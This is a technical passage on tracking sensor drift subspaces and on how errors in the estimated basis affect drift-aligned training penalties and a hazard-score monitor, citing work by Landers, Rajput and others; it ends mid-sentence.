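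They also tested how well several methods follow a moving subspace, using 200 features, ten true directions and vectors with 70% of the entries missing. When the subspace changed abruptly after 4,000 vectors, two incremental methods that rely heavily on past data recovered poorly. The same two failed to converge when the subspace rotated slowly. The other methods followed the rotation but were less accurate than with a fixed subspace, because they track the data without predicting how the subspace will move next. Conditions were otherwise favourable, since every method was given the true rank and there was almost no noise.

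With more noise, the step size matters a great deal. Theory often assumes steps that shrink over time, which lets the estimate settle, but a basis with ever smaller steps eventually stops following the drift. Balzano and colleagues therefore prefer a small fixed step for a moving subspace. They give an equation for the accuracy of Oja's rule with a single direction and many features. Its steady state for complete data is

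$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1 - \tau q^2/2}{1 + \tau q/2}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle to the true direction, $q$ is the noise variance in each direction divided by the mean square of the drift, and $\tau$ is $p$ times the step size after scaling the drift to a mean square of 1.

Suppose an engineer skips the block means and gives the rule whitened differences between single readings, with a mean shift of 0.5 between the readings in each pair. The noise variance is 2 in each direction and the squared shift is 0.25, so $q = 8$. With 128 features and $\tau = 0.01$, the estimate settles about 36° from the true direction and has a memory of roughly 13,000 pairs. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.001 lowers the error to 11° but lengthens the memory to about 130,000 pairs. Above $\tau = 1/32$, the estimate carries no information about the drift. Updating after every reading therefore does not make the basis respond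 faster, because the noise still requires a long memory.

### Balancing noise against lag

The simplest rolling estimate of a single direction is one long difference, $\hat\mu_b - \hat\mu_{b-W}$. Under a steady drift, it contains $W$ times the movement of a single step and, as shown earlier, no more noise than a single step. If $c$ is the tangent of the error angle for one step, the tangent for the long difference is $c/W$, which for small angles is approximately the angle in radians.

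If the drift direction turns by an angle $\omega$ per block, the long difference also contains outdated movement. It adds up steps whose directions range from the present one to one about $\omega W$ behind, so it points roughly halfway between them and lags by about $\omega W/2$. The two errors add up to

$$E(W) = \frac{c}{W} + \frac{\omega W}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative $-c/W^2 + \omega/2$ to zero gives the best window:

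$$W^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\omega}}.$$

At this length the two errors are equal. In high dimensions the noise is nearly orthogonal to the lag, so adding the squares of the errors would be more accurate, but this gives the same $W^*$.

In the earlier stream, with 128 independent features, 800 readings per block and a shift of 0.5 per block, the estimate from one step had an error of 48°, so $c = 1.127$. If the drift direction turns by 2° (0.035 radians) per block, the best window is $\sqrt{2.254/0.035} \approx 8$ blocks.

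| Window $W$ (blocks) | Angle from noise | Angle from lag | Share of the current drift's energy captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29° | 2° | 76% |
| 4 | 16° | 4° | 92% |
| 8 | 8° | 8° | 96% |
| 16 | 4° | 16° | 92% |
| 24 | 3° | 24° | 83% |

Halving or doubling the best window lowers the captured energy by only about four percentage points, so a rough guess for $c$ and $\omega$ is good enough. The best window length also varies inversely with only the square root of the turning rate. If the direction turned 20 times more slowly, by 0.1° per block, the best window would be only about 4.5 times longer.

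The noise formula from the section on mean differences gives $c$ if $n$ is the effective number of independent readings. The turning rate is harder to measure, because noise alone makes successive estimates point in different directions. Running the backtest for windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks and choosing the one that captures the most energy in the following block is easier. For a matrix that averages many short differences, the formula is only a starting point, but the same backtest works.

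The derivation assumes that the drift has a constant speed and turns at a constant rate. But an array might drift in one direction for two years and then in another after a repair. A window that suits the first two years would be far too long just after the repair.

### Letting the data choose the window

Statisticians have developed methods that choose a window without knowing how fast the distribution moves. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start with the latest observation and keep doubling the window. At each step they compare the averages of a family of functions over the last $r$ observations with the averages over the last $2r$. The algorithm accepts the doubled window as long as

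$$\|\hat P_r - \hat P_{2r}\|_{\mathcal F} \le 4\,S(r),$$

where the left side is the largest disagreement over the family $\mathcal F$ and $S(r)$ is a bound on the statistical error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt r$. A larger disagreement means that the older data must differ from the present, so the algorithm stops.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses its window length without estimating the drift itself, which is often impossible when each moment supplies only one observation. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best achievable trade-off between statistical error and drift, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. If the distribution moves back and forth, changing at every step but never getting far from its present state, the algorithm can keep a long window, whereas a rule based on the size of each step would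 shorten it.

The guarantee covers families of functions and independent observations, and the paper works it out for binary classification and linear regression. It does not directly cover subspaces. One could extend it by choosing the functions $(u^\top d)^2$ for all unit vectors $u$. The disagreement is then the operator norm of the difference between two averages of $dd^\top$, and the Davis–Kahan theorem uses this norm to bound the angle between the corresponding subspaces. The bound is useful only if there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues, which the original guarantee does not require.

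Block-mean differences also violate the independence condition, because consecutive differences share a block mean. The engineer can avoid this overlap by subtracting the mean of the even days in the previous block from the mean of the odd days in the current block, so that no day enters two differences. This roughly doubles the noise variance.

The size of the constants is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the differences have length at most 1, both constants in $S(r)$ equal 1, and the allowed failure probability is 5%. The disagreement between $r$ and $2r$ observations then cannot exceed 0.5, but the threshold stays above 0.5 until $r$ passes 2,000. With two-week blocks, the algorithm would use the entire record for at least the first 80 years. The engineer could still use the doubling idea, but would have to set the thresholds by shuffling or simulation and give up the formal guarantee.

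The doubling algorithm must be given in advance how much the statistical error falls when the window doubles. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) removes this requirement for discrete distributions with an algorithm that uses an error bound computed from the data and compares each new window with all the shorter ones on its list.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also compare windows of different lengths, but to estimate the current mean of one bounded quantity, such as a model's loss. For each window $k$ they compute the average $\hat\mu_k$ and a noise allowance $\hat\psi_k$ from the sample variance. The estimated bias is

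$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \le k}\big(|\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\big)_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The method picks the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$.

Suppose that windows of 1, 4 and 16 blocks give averages of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.20, with allowances of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The four-block average agrees with the one-block average within their combined allowance, so its total is just its own allowance, 0.10. The 16-block average differs from the four-block average by 0.26, which exceeds their combined allowance by 0.11. Adding its own allowance of 0.05 gives a total of 0.16. The one-block window has a total of 0.20, so the method chooses the four-block window, which has the smallest total.

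Han and colleagues prove that the error is at most the best window's bound on bias plus noise, up to a logarithmic factor. If the mean changes by at most $\Delta$ per period and each period has one observation, the best window is proportional to $\Delta^{-2/3}$ and the error to $\Delta^{1/3}$. For the long difference, the best window is proportional to $\omega^{-1/2}$ and the error to $\omega^{1/2}$. A long difference gains more from each extra block because the movement it measures keeps growing, while averaging a scalar only reduces its noise by a factor of $\sqrt W$.

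This guarantee doesn't cover subspaces either, but it can help with the decision to publish. The fraction of each difference's energy that a fixed basis captures lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed without labels. Han and colleagues compare two models by applying their method to the difference between the models' losses. The engineer could instead apply it to the difference between the fractions captured by the old and new bases. The differences whose energy is measured must be independent, and their noise must not have affected either basis.

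One could also compare directions estimated from windows of different lengths, instead of averages, and use the angle $c/W$ as the noise allowance. With the numbers from the window example, this rule would give a window of about 17 blocks, roughly twice the best length, because it detects a lag only once it exceeds the noise. The estimate would still capture about 91% of the current drift's energy, compared with 96% at the best length.

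### Abrupt changes and old data

After an abrupt change, a rolling estimate still contains movement from before the change. Suppose the drift turns by 90° overnight and continues at the same speed. A long difference across eight blocks turns gradually, so it is 72° from the new direction after two blocks and 45° after four. By contrast, with $\lambda = 7/9$ and a rank of one, the top eigenvector of the exponentially weighted matrix stays on the old direction for two blocks and switches completely in the third, when the new direction has more than half of the weight.

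When the drift changes direction, the published basis typically starts to capture much less of each new movement, and the second eigenvalue grows. A second estimate with a memory of two or three blocks helps confirm the change. If this short estimate captures clearly more energy than the published basis in two consecutive blocks, the engineer can discard the older differences and restart $M$ from the date of the change. The new basis will be noisy at first, with an error of 29° after two blocks in the running example, so it is reasonable to keep both directions for a while as a basis of rank two.

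After a single jump, such as a sensor replacement, the engineer should instead leave that step out of $M$, as in the backtest, and keep the older data.

### Seasons that cancel

A twelve-month difference isolates ageing from the seasons, but a monitor that relies on it misses the seasonal movement. Suppose the mean follows an annual cycle of amplitude 1 along one direction and ages by 0.05 a month along another. In the months when the season changes fastest, the mean moves by about 0.5 along the seasonal direction, so the ageing direction captures only about 1% of that month's energy.

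In a backtest, this cancellation makes the captured energy collapse as the window approaches a full cycle. Averaging the outer products of one-month differences prevents it, but an estimate with a short memory can still lose the seasonal drift. With $\lambda = 7/9$ and monthly blocks, a difference from the same month last year has only 5% of the newest one's weight, so each season's drift has to be estimated again. The engineer can instead keep two matrices, one of twelve-month differences for ageing and one of short differences with a memory of several years for the season.

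Seasonal data should also be compared with data from the same part of the cycle. Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2023), in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity*, studied systems that switch between several normal states. They extended Tveten's simulations, described earlier, and compared each changed system either with its own normal state or with an average over all the states. Every principal component was more sensitive to changes when compared with the matching state, and the gain was largest for the components that were already most sensitive. They also applied the method to road traffic, where it detected the start of a weekend and of a bank holiday.

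Suppose a sensor normally averages 0 on weekdays and 4 at weekends, and its weekday average rises to 1. If both states are equally common, the overall average is normally 2. The new weekday value is 1 away from that average, while the normal values are each 2 away, so the change looks harmless. Compared with earlier weekdays, it is a clear shift of 1. To detect such shifts with a rolling estimate, the engineer stores a separate mean for each state and takes differences only within a state. Bette and colleagues assume in their simulations that the current state is known, which is realistic for weekdays but less so for the mixture of gases in front of a sensor.

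### Eigenvectors that change places

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, their individual eigenvectors are unstable even when the plane they span is stable, as described in the section on rank. In a rolling estimate, these eigenvectors can swap columns from one block to the next. The sign of each eigenvector is also arbitrary, so a direction can appear to turn by 180° between blocks.

The symptom is a large change in individual columns while the captured energy stays the same. The correction is to compare the projections $VV^\top$, which depend on neither order nor sign:

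$$\|V_1V_1^\top - V_2V_2^\top\|_F^2 = 2\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. For the same reason, nobody should average bases column by column. The average of $v$ and $-v$ is zero, although both describe the same direction. The engineer should average the projections and take the top eigenvectors of the result.

To plot individual directions over time, the engineer first aligns the new basis with the old one by computing the singular value decomposition $V_{\text{new}}^\top V_{\text{old}} = PSQ^\top$ and replacing $V_{\text{new}}$ with $V_{\text{new}}PQ^\top$. The aligned basis spans the same subspace as $V_{\text{new}}$, and its columns are as close as possible to the old ones.

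Projections do not help if the swap happens at the cutoff, because the subspace itself changes. With eigenvalues of 1.00, 0.30 and 0.29 and a rank of two, exchanging the last two eigenvectors makes the largest principal angle 90°, but the captured share of $M$ falls only from 81.8% to 81.1%. The engineer can use a rank of one or three, or require a minimum gain in the captured share before replacing the published basis.

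### Blocks with few readings or little drift

If a plant closes for a holiday, a block may contain 40 readings instead of 800. In the 128-feature example, the noise in the next difference then has a typical length of 1.8, against 0.5 for the real movement. The same inaccurate mean enters the following difference with the opposite sign, so a large false movement appears and then reverses in the next block. The matrix uses squared differences, so it counts this false movement twice.

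Subtracting $N_b$ does not solve this, because it removes a small amount from each of the 128 directions, while the error lies along only one. A better solution is to skip the short block and compare the next full block with the last full one, or to define blocks by the number of readings rather than by the calendar.

There may also be plenty of readings but hardly any drift. Each update to the matrix then reduces the weight on past drift and adds only noise. In the running example with $\lambda = 7/9$, the noise can outweigh what remains of the old drift direction after four or five such blocks. The leading eigenvalue shrinks, the estimates from alternate days stop agreeing, and the candidate direction changes each fortnight. Control engineers call a similar problem estimator wind-up.

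The acceptance checks should stop most of these candidates, but by then the matrix has lost the older evidence. To preserve that evidence, the engineer can update $M$ only when the new difference is larger than noise would explain. Very slow drift may fail this test in every block, so the engineer should also test a difference across many blocks. A preserved basis may still be wrong when the drift resumes, so the engineer should date it to the last movement that supported it.

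## What an inaccurate subspace costs in training

A monitor can replace a bad basis at the end of the next block, but the effect of a bad basis on training stays in the frozen model's weights until the engineer retrains it. Retraining doesn't require new labels, since the engineer can combine a new basis with the old labelled data, but it does require another round of validation. (Worked examples and derivations below that name no source are original, and their numbers are invented.)

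### The aligned and mixed penalties

The drift-aligned penalty adds one term to the training loss. Landers also proposes an extension, anisotropic DTR, which adds a weaker penalty on all the directions orthogonal to the basis. With both terms, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|J_f(X)V\|_F^2 + \lambda_\perp\,\mathbb{E}\|J_f(X)(I-VV^\top)\|_F^2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_\perp \le \lambda.$$

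Setting $\lambda_\perp = 0$ gives the aligned penalty, and $\lambda_\perp = \lambda$ gives the isotropic one. Values in between give a mixed penalty. The engineer doesn't need a basis for the orthogonal directions, because the two penalty terms together equal

$$\lambda_\perp\,\mathbb{E}\|J_f\|_F^2 + (\lambda-\lambda_\perp)\,\mathbb{E}\|J_fV\|_F^2.$$

Adding noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect. If the noise is small and has covariance $\Sigma'$, the mean squared change in the output is about $\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}(J_f\Sigma'J_f^\top)$, and training with squared loss penalises that change. Rajput recommends noise of equal variance in every direction as a simple isotropic penalty. For a mixed penalty, the noise would have a larger variance along $V$.

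All these penalties average the Jacobian over the training inputs, but the Jacobian-velocity bound uses the inputs that arrive during deployment. Even if $V$ is exactly right, a nonlinear model could therefore be flat along $V$ at every training input and steep along it at readings taken two years later. Evaluating the penalty at training inputs shifted along $V$ by a plausible amount would reduce this risk.

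### How a model can satisfy a misdirected penalty

In the early note on drift–tangent regularization, Landers describes the effect of an angular error $\theta$ with the formula

$$\|J\hat v\|^2 = \|Jv\|^2\cos^2\theta + \|Ju\|^2\sin^2\theta,$$

where $v$ is the true drift direction, $\hat v$ the estimate, and $u$ the direction at right angles to $v$ towards which the estimate leans. According to this formula, the penalty can reach zero only if the model ignores both $v$ and $u$ (unless the estimate is exactly right or exactly orthogonal). But expanding the square also produces a cross term, $2\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\langle Jv, Ju\rangle$, which can be negative. The preprint includes this term in its analysis of the hazard score.

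Because of the cross term, a model can incur no penalty and still be sensitive to the drift. Suppose the inputs drift along $(0, 1)$, but the estimated direction is $(0.34, 0.94)$, which is 20° off. A linear model with weights $(0.94, -0.34)$ has zero penalty because its score doesn't change along the estimated direction. Each unit of real drift still changes its score by $-0.34$.

### The rotation test

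Landers measured the effect of such errors by rotating the penalised direction away from the true one on the synthetic stream with one drifting coordinate. Compared with a correctly aligned penalty, a 20° error multiplied volatility by 1.39 and terminal risk (the expected loss at the end of deployment) by 1.18. Both were still far below their values for ordinary training.

At a penalty strength of 0.03, the Landers project page gives terminal risks of 0.189 without a penalty, 0.165 with an isotropic penalty and 0.131 with an aligned one. If the rotation test used the same strength, the 20° error raised the aligned penalty's terminal risk to about 0.155, still below the isotropic penalty's.

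With a basis orthogonal to the drift, volatility was 29.6 times as high as with the aligned penalty. The squared sensitivity along the drift was 18.9 times as high, and the derivative energy, the integral of $r'(t)^2$, was 39.8 times as high. Landers concludes that the penalty's effect largely disappears.

The published figures don't show whether the orthogonal penalty was worse than no penalty. In another experiment on the synthetic stream, ordinary training had 13.6 times the volatility of the aligned penalty and about 22 times the squared sensitivity. If these ratios also apply to the rotation test, the orthogonal penalty more than doubled the volatility of ordinary training but slightly reduced its sensitivity to the drift. This odd combination could also arise if the two experiments used different penalty strengths.

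In the earlier Air Quality results, one random plane raised both error and volatility in most seeds, which suggests that a badly chosen direction can do harm on real data.

An orthogonal penalty can do harm because the model compensates for the information it loses. Suppose two sensors measure a target of variance 1, each with an independent error of variance 0.25, and only the second sensor will drift. Without a penalty, the best linear model gives each sensor a weight of 0.44. A very strong penalty on the first sensor pushes its weight to almost zero and raises the second sensor's weight to 0.8. The same drift then adds 3.24 times as much squared error as it would without the penalty. Volatility, the variance of the risk, rises by the square of that factor, or about 10.5.

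### A direction that no penalty strength can reach

*The Matching Principle* turns the problem into a theorem about linear models. Rajput starts from the weights $w_0$ that training would choose without a penalty, and replaces the task loss with the squared distance from those weights. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w-w_0\|^2 + \lambda\,w^\top\Sigma'w,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma'$ describes which directions the penalty covers. For the aligned penalty it is $VV^\top$, and for the isotropic penalty it is $I$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

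$$w_\lambda = (I+2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}w_0.$$

Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the label-preserving movements $\Delta$ of the inputs during deployment. The mean squared change in the model's output is then $w_\lambda^\top\Sigma w_\lambda$, which Rajput calls the deployment drift.

If the penalty ignores a direction $q$, then $\Sigma'q = 0$ and the weight along $q$ stays the same for every $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, all the other weights shrink to zero and $w_\lambda$ approaches the projection of $w_0$ onto the directions that the penalty ignores. Rajput proves that the output drift disappears in this limit, for every $w_0$ in the span of the movement, only if the penalty covers that whole span. Otherwise, for some $w_0$, the drift stays above a fixed positive value however large $\lambda$ is. An isotropic penalty covers every direction and divides the output drift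 by $(1+2\lambda)^2$, so the drift approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows.

The rank-one case shows how large the floor can be. Suppose all the movement is along a unit vector $u$, and the penalty acts along a unit vector $\hat v$ at an angle $\theta$ to it. If $w_0 = u$, the limiting weights are $u - \cos\theta\,\hat v$. Their component along $u$ is

$$1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta,$$

so the fraction of the output drift that remains is $\sin^4\theta$. This is 1.4% at 20° and 56% at 60°.

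The next table gives the remaining fraction at a finite strength, $\lambda = 10$, for an aligned penalty, a mixed penalty with $\lambda_\perp = 1$ and an isotropic penalty. The last row shows how much each penalty harms the model.

| | Aligned | Mixed | Isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift left, exact direction | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Output drift left, 20° error | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Output drift left, 40° error | 19% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
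| Output drift left, 60° error | 58% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Output drift left, 90° error | 100% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Weight kept on a signal orthogonal to the penalised direction | 100% | 33% | 5% |

The error also grows as the basis ages. If the basis is exact at training and the drift direction then turns 2° every two weeks, as in the earlier rolling-estimate example, the error reaches 20° after 20 weeks and 60° after 60 weeks. At this strength, the aligned penalty would lose more than half its effect in a little over a year.

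### Why the theorem doesn't simply favour isotropic penalties

The isotropic penalty leaves no floor because a very strong one reduces every weight to zero, and a model with constant output can't drift. In the linear-quadratic model, a weaker isotropic penalty multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The ratio of the drift response to the signal response therefore doesn't change, and a linear classifier with a threshold at zero makes the same decisions as it would without the penalty.

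Rajput recognises part of this difficulty. He measures drift in a model's internal representation. Dividing that representation by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten reduces the measured drift a hundredfold without changing any prediction. The theorem rules this out by holding the layers above the representation fixed, but ordinary training changes those layers.

Isotropic penalties can do more on real data, where features have different variances and are correlated. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks weights most along directions in which the training inputs vary little, so drift along those directions matters less. In one test, Rajput used ridge regression on 50 synthetic features with strong noise in a five-dimensional subspace at deployment. The mean squared error was 0.553 without protection, 0.529 with a wrong subspace, 0.409 with isotropic protection and 0.101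 with the true noise subspace. Isotropic protection was better than using a wrong subspace, but it achieved only about a third of the improvement that the true subspace did.

The fourth-power formula can also underestimate the output drift that remains under an aligned penalty. It assumes that the unpenalised model responds only along the drift direction, but a useful model probably relies more on the signal. Suppose the model's weight along a signal direction $z$ is three times its weight along $u$. If the estimate leans 20° from $u$ towards $z$, a very strong penalty leaves 72% of the output drift, compared with 1.4% under the formula. If the estimate leans 20° the other way, 117% remains, so the penalty makes the model more sensitive to the drift. As in the earlier example, the penalty term is small because the model's sensitivities to $u$ and $z$ offset each other.

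A weaker penalty limits this damage, because balancing the weights in this way then reduces the total loss by less. This is one argument for Rajput's advice to cap the penalty relative to the task loss. With a cap of 30% of the task loss, for instance, the penalty makes up at most 23% of the total loss.

### What happens in deep networks

Rajput proves the theorem for linear models only. For networks whose Jacobian is nearly constant, he gives an approximate version for the isotropic penalty, but he makes no such claim for aligned penalties when the Jacobian varies. A general result for deep networks is still an open problem.

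His experiments suggest that the choice of directions matters in deep networks, but perhaps less under an ordinary penalty than the theorem implies. He trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and added noise to the test images within a known 16-dimensional subspace. One version of the experiment removed the chosen directions outright, and the other used a penalty of ordinary strength. The table gives the mean accuracy on the noisy images over five seeds.

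| Method | No protection | Isotropic | Correct subspace | Wrong subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the directions | 39.9% | 65.5% | 75.8% | 44.1% |
| Training penalty | 44.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |

When Rajput removed the directions outright, the results followed the order the theorem predicts. With the penalty, the wrong subspace raised accuracy by almost 18 points and did as well as the isotropic version. He suggests that the floor need not appear at moderate penalty strengths. In the linear model, however, the penalty's strength doesn't affect sensitivity along a completely missed direction, so something outside that model must explain the improvement. Shared weights are a likely explanation, because a convolutional network applies the same filters all over an image, and flattening its response to one pattern probably flattens its response to others.

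This helps explain why a random plane worked so well on the Tetouan data. It also means an improvement over the unpenalised model is weak evidence that the estimated direction is correct, so a model trained with a wrong basis is always needed as a control. Rajput recommends comparing a matched penalty with both a wrong-axis penalty and an isotropic one.

Using an uncertain estimate can still be worse than using none. On Office-31, the dataset without a usable eigenvalue gap, Rajput's estimated subspace lowered the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 67.2% to 64.5%.

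### The gas-sensor study

The gas-sensor archive provides the strongest field evidence for an aligned penalty. Landers estimated the rank-four basis from labelled calibration exposures in the first five of the archive's ten chronological batches.

This basis lowered the mean cross-entropy during deployment from 2.151 to 1.244 and did better than all ten random bases. A basis no better than random would still rank first one time in 11, so the ranking alone is modest evidence. The size of the gap is more convincing, since the random bases barely changed the cross-entropy on average.

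The cross-entropy also suggests that the unpenalised classifier was badly overconfident. Assigning equal probabilities to six gases gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, so the classifier scored worse than a uniform guess. Dividing its scores by a large enough constant would have lowered the cross-entropy to about 1.79 without changing which gas it ranked first. At least 0.36 of the total improvement of 0.91 therefore required no knowledge of the drift. The aligned penalty did considerably better than 1.79, so it must have preserved some gas information that survived the ageing.

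Landers then compared the aligned penalty with a mixed penalty whose strengths were chosen on validation data. The mixed penalty had lower cross-entropy and lower volatility in all ten matched seeds, and it kept much more accuracy than isotropic smoothing. Landers interprets the orthogonal part as protecting against movement that the basis misses. This is plausible because four noisy differences are unlikely to span all the later ageing of a 128-feature array.

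The mixed penalty may also help by reducing overconfidence. A weak penalty in every direction makes the scores less extreme, which can reduce cross-entropy and volatility even if the basis already contains all the drift. Rescaling each model's scores on the validation data before comparing them could separate the two explanations. If the mixed penalty's advantage then disappeared, it would have come from less extreme scores rather than a better response to the drift.

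### Ageing or the order of the measurements?

A possible objection to the gas-sensor study is that the mixture of gases also differs between batches. Landers weights the gases equally when evaluating the classifiers, so changes in their proportions don't directly affect the risk, but acknowledges that the concentrations also change between deployment batches. A batch with lower concentrations may be harder to classify even if no sensor has aged.

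Knowing the gases and concentrations helps keep these differences out of the basis. One can fit each feature's response to gas and concentration, subtract the fitted response, and estimate the drift from the residuals. If sensor ageing adds the same offset to every reading, this works even when the laboratory measures the gases in the same order in every batch. Suppose a sensor's baseline rises by 0.1 a week, and each batch measures ethanol in its first week and acetone in its fifth. The fit attributes the 0.4 rise between these measurements to acetone in every batch, so the error cancels in the difference between batches.

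The correction works less well for a gas that appears in only one batch. The fitted response to that gas then includes any ageing in those readings, so the gas contributes nothing to the estimated drift. The fitted response may also have the wrong shape. If a sensor's response levels off at high concentrations but the fit is a straight line, a batch with higher concentrations leaves residuals that look like drift.

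The objection would still apply to the classifier even if the basis were perfect. If the training batches measured different gases at different times, the sensor baseline helps predict the gas because it varies with the time of measurement. A classifier could learn to rely on the baseline and fail when the order changed. An aligned penalty would discourage this, so some of the improvement may come from reducing the classifier's reliance on the order of the training measurements. The improvement would still be real, but an operator who took calibration measurements in random order might see less of it.

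Using the residualised basis therefore removes most of the objection as it applies to the estimated direction, provided that the response model is good and the same gases recur. It does not show how much of the gain in cross-entropy comes from sensor ageing. Repeating the comparison only on gas and concentration pairs that occur both before and during deployment would help, but an experiment with gases in random order would be better.

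### Choosing a penalty

Landers recommends a strong penalty along the expected drift and only as much orthogonal smoothing as the remaining movement requires. Rajput recommends an isotropic penalty unless the directions are known and the gap between eigenvalues is clear. These recommendations are compatible because the best ratio of drift penalty to orthogonal smoothing depends on how much of the movement the basis captures.

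For a linear model with squared loss and centred inputs, label-preserving movement that is independent of the inputs adds exactly $w^\top\Sigma w$ to the expected error. The best penalty matrix is then $\Sigma$ itself. Suppose a rank-$k$ basis captures a fraction $C$ of the movement among $p$ features. The average movement per direction is $C/k$ inside the basis and $(1-C)/(p-k)$ outside it, which suggests the ratio

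$$\frac{\lambda_\perp}{\lambda} = \frac{(1-C)/(p-k)}{C/k}.$$

The ratio $\lambda_\perp/\lambda$ is zero if the basis captures all of the movement and one if it captures only a fraction $k/p$, the average for a random subspace, in which case the penalty is isotropic. With 128 features and a rank of four, $\lambda_\perp$ should be about $\lambda/280$ if the basis captures 90% of the movement and about $\lambda/31$ if it captures half.

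$C$ should be estimated from a backtest over a period as long as the planned deployment. Sampling noise should first be removed from the held-out movement, for example with the split-half products described earlier. The formula assumes the missed movement is equally likely in every remaining direction, so the ratio is only a starting value for validation.

I would use an aligned penalty alone only if reference samples confirm that the directions are nuisance drift and the angular error is likely to stay below about 20° until the next retraining. If the directions are real but the estimate is noisy, incomplete or likely to go out of date, a mixed penalty is the better default. If the basis captures no more movement in held-out data than the controls do, a weak isotropic penalty is safer.

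An isotropic penalty is also safer if the estimated directions may carry information about the target, because an aligned or mixed penalty would suppress that information most strongly. If even a weak isotropic penalty reduces accuracy too much, the engineer should train without one and put the effort into reference measurements.

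## What an inaccurate subspace does to monitoring

The operator can't change the training penalty once the model is frozen, but can still monitor drift that may affect its output. Landers's hazard score combines the speed of the drift with the model's sensitivity along the estimated drift direction. An error in the direction can raise or lower the score, while sampling noise raises it on average. (Derivations and worked examples below that name no source are original, and their numbers are invented.)

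### The hazard score

Landers defines the drift speed $s_t$, the sensitivity $G_t$ and the hazard score $h_t$ as

$$s_t = \frac{\|\hat\mu_t - \hat\mu_{t-\Delta}\|}{\Delta}, \qquad G_t = \mathbb{E}\,\|J_f(X_t)V_t\|_F^2, \qquad h_t = s_t^2\,G_t,$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the mean of the current block, $\Delta$ is the lag in blocks, and $V_t$ is the current estimate of the drift subspace. The expectation is an average over the readings in the current block. If a classifier has several classes, the average of the class scores should first be subtracted from each score, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

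In the earlier toy classifier with score $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, a shift of 0.2 in $x_1$ gives a hazard score of $0.04 \times 9 = 0.36$. The same shift in $x_2$ gives 0.0004.

With a basis of rank two or more, the hazard score can be much too large, because it multiplies the total speed by the summed sensitivity of all the directions. If the basis contains both sensors and only $x_2$ moves, the score is $0.04 \times 9.01 = 0.36$, as if $x_1$ had moved. Replacing the product with $\mathbb{E}\,\|J_f V V^\top d\|^2$, where $d$ is the latest block-mean difference, avoids this because the new expression uses the actual movement within the basis.

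Landers's experiments on the two regression datasets use a single direction, $d/\|d\|$, and a lag of one block. The length of $d$ then cancels, which leaves

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f(X_t)^\top d)^2\big].$$

For a linear model, the hazard score is the squared change in the average output, so the operator could log the average output instead of computing the Jacobian. The two differ for a nonlinear model. If the output rises with a sensor's reading for half the inputs and falls for the other half, drift in that sensor may leave the average output unchanged but still give a high hazard score.

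### How an angular error changes the sensitivity

Suppose the true drift direction is $v$ and the estimate is $\hat v = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $v$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|J_f\hat v\|^2 = \cos^2\theta\;\mathbb{E}\|J_fv\|^2 + \sin^2\theta\;\mathbb{E}\|J_fu\|^2 + 2\sin\theta\cos\theta\;\mathbb{E}\langle J_fv, J_fu\rangle.$$

The first term is the aligned sensitivity that the monitor should measure. The second comes from the orthogonal direction in the estimate. The third is the overlap between the model's responses to the two directions, and it can be negative.

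Landers concludes that a small angular error mainly rescales the aligned term, while a large one shifts the weight to the orthogonal term. This is true when the overlap is small. But at 20°, the coefficients of the aligned, orthogonal and overlap terms are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.64, so the overlap can matter a lot. If a linear model has a weight of 1 along the drift and 3 along a signal direction, its true squared sensitivity to the drift is 1. An estimate that leans 20° towards the signal gives 3.9, and one that leans 20° the other way gives 0.007.

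A drift-aligned penalty makes an error of the second kind more likely, because training reduces the model's sensitivity along the estimated direction. In the earlier linear model with zero penalty, a monitor using the penalised direction would report zero sensitivity, although each unit of drift changes the model's score by 0.34. The monitor therefore needs its own estimate of the current drift direction rather than the training basis.

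### Sampling noise in the score

The squared length of a block-mean difference includes the squared length of its sampling error. For independent readings in two blocks of size $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

With 128 standardised features and 800 readings per block, noise adds an average of $2 \times 128/800 = 0.32$ to the measured squared speed. If the true shift has length 0.5, its square is 0.25, so the measured value averages 0.57. If a logging fault then removes half the readings from both blocks, the noise doubles to 0.64 and the average rises by 56% to 0.89, even though the drift has not changed.

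The hazard score has its own noise floor, because only noise that affects the model's output contributes to it. When the direction comes from the latest difference, the floor is approximately

$$\frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_f\,\Sigma\,J_f^\top\big].$$

For a linear model, the expectation is the variance of the output within a block. If this variance is 4 and each block has 800 readings, the floor is 0.01, which equals the contribution of a drift that moves the output by 0.1 per block. With that drift, the measured hazard score averages 0.02 but usually falls between 0 and 0.09.

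The split-half products described earlier remove this floor. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the differences from two independent halves of each block, then

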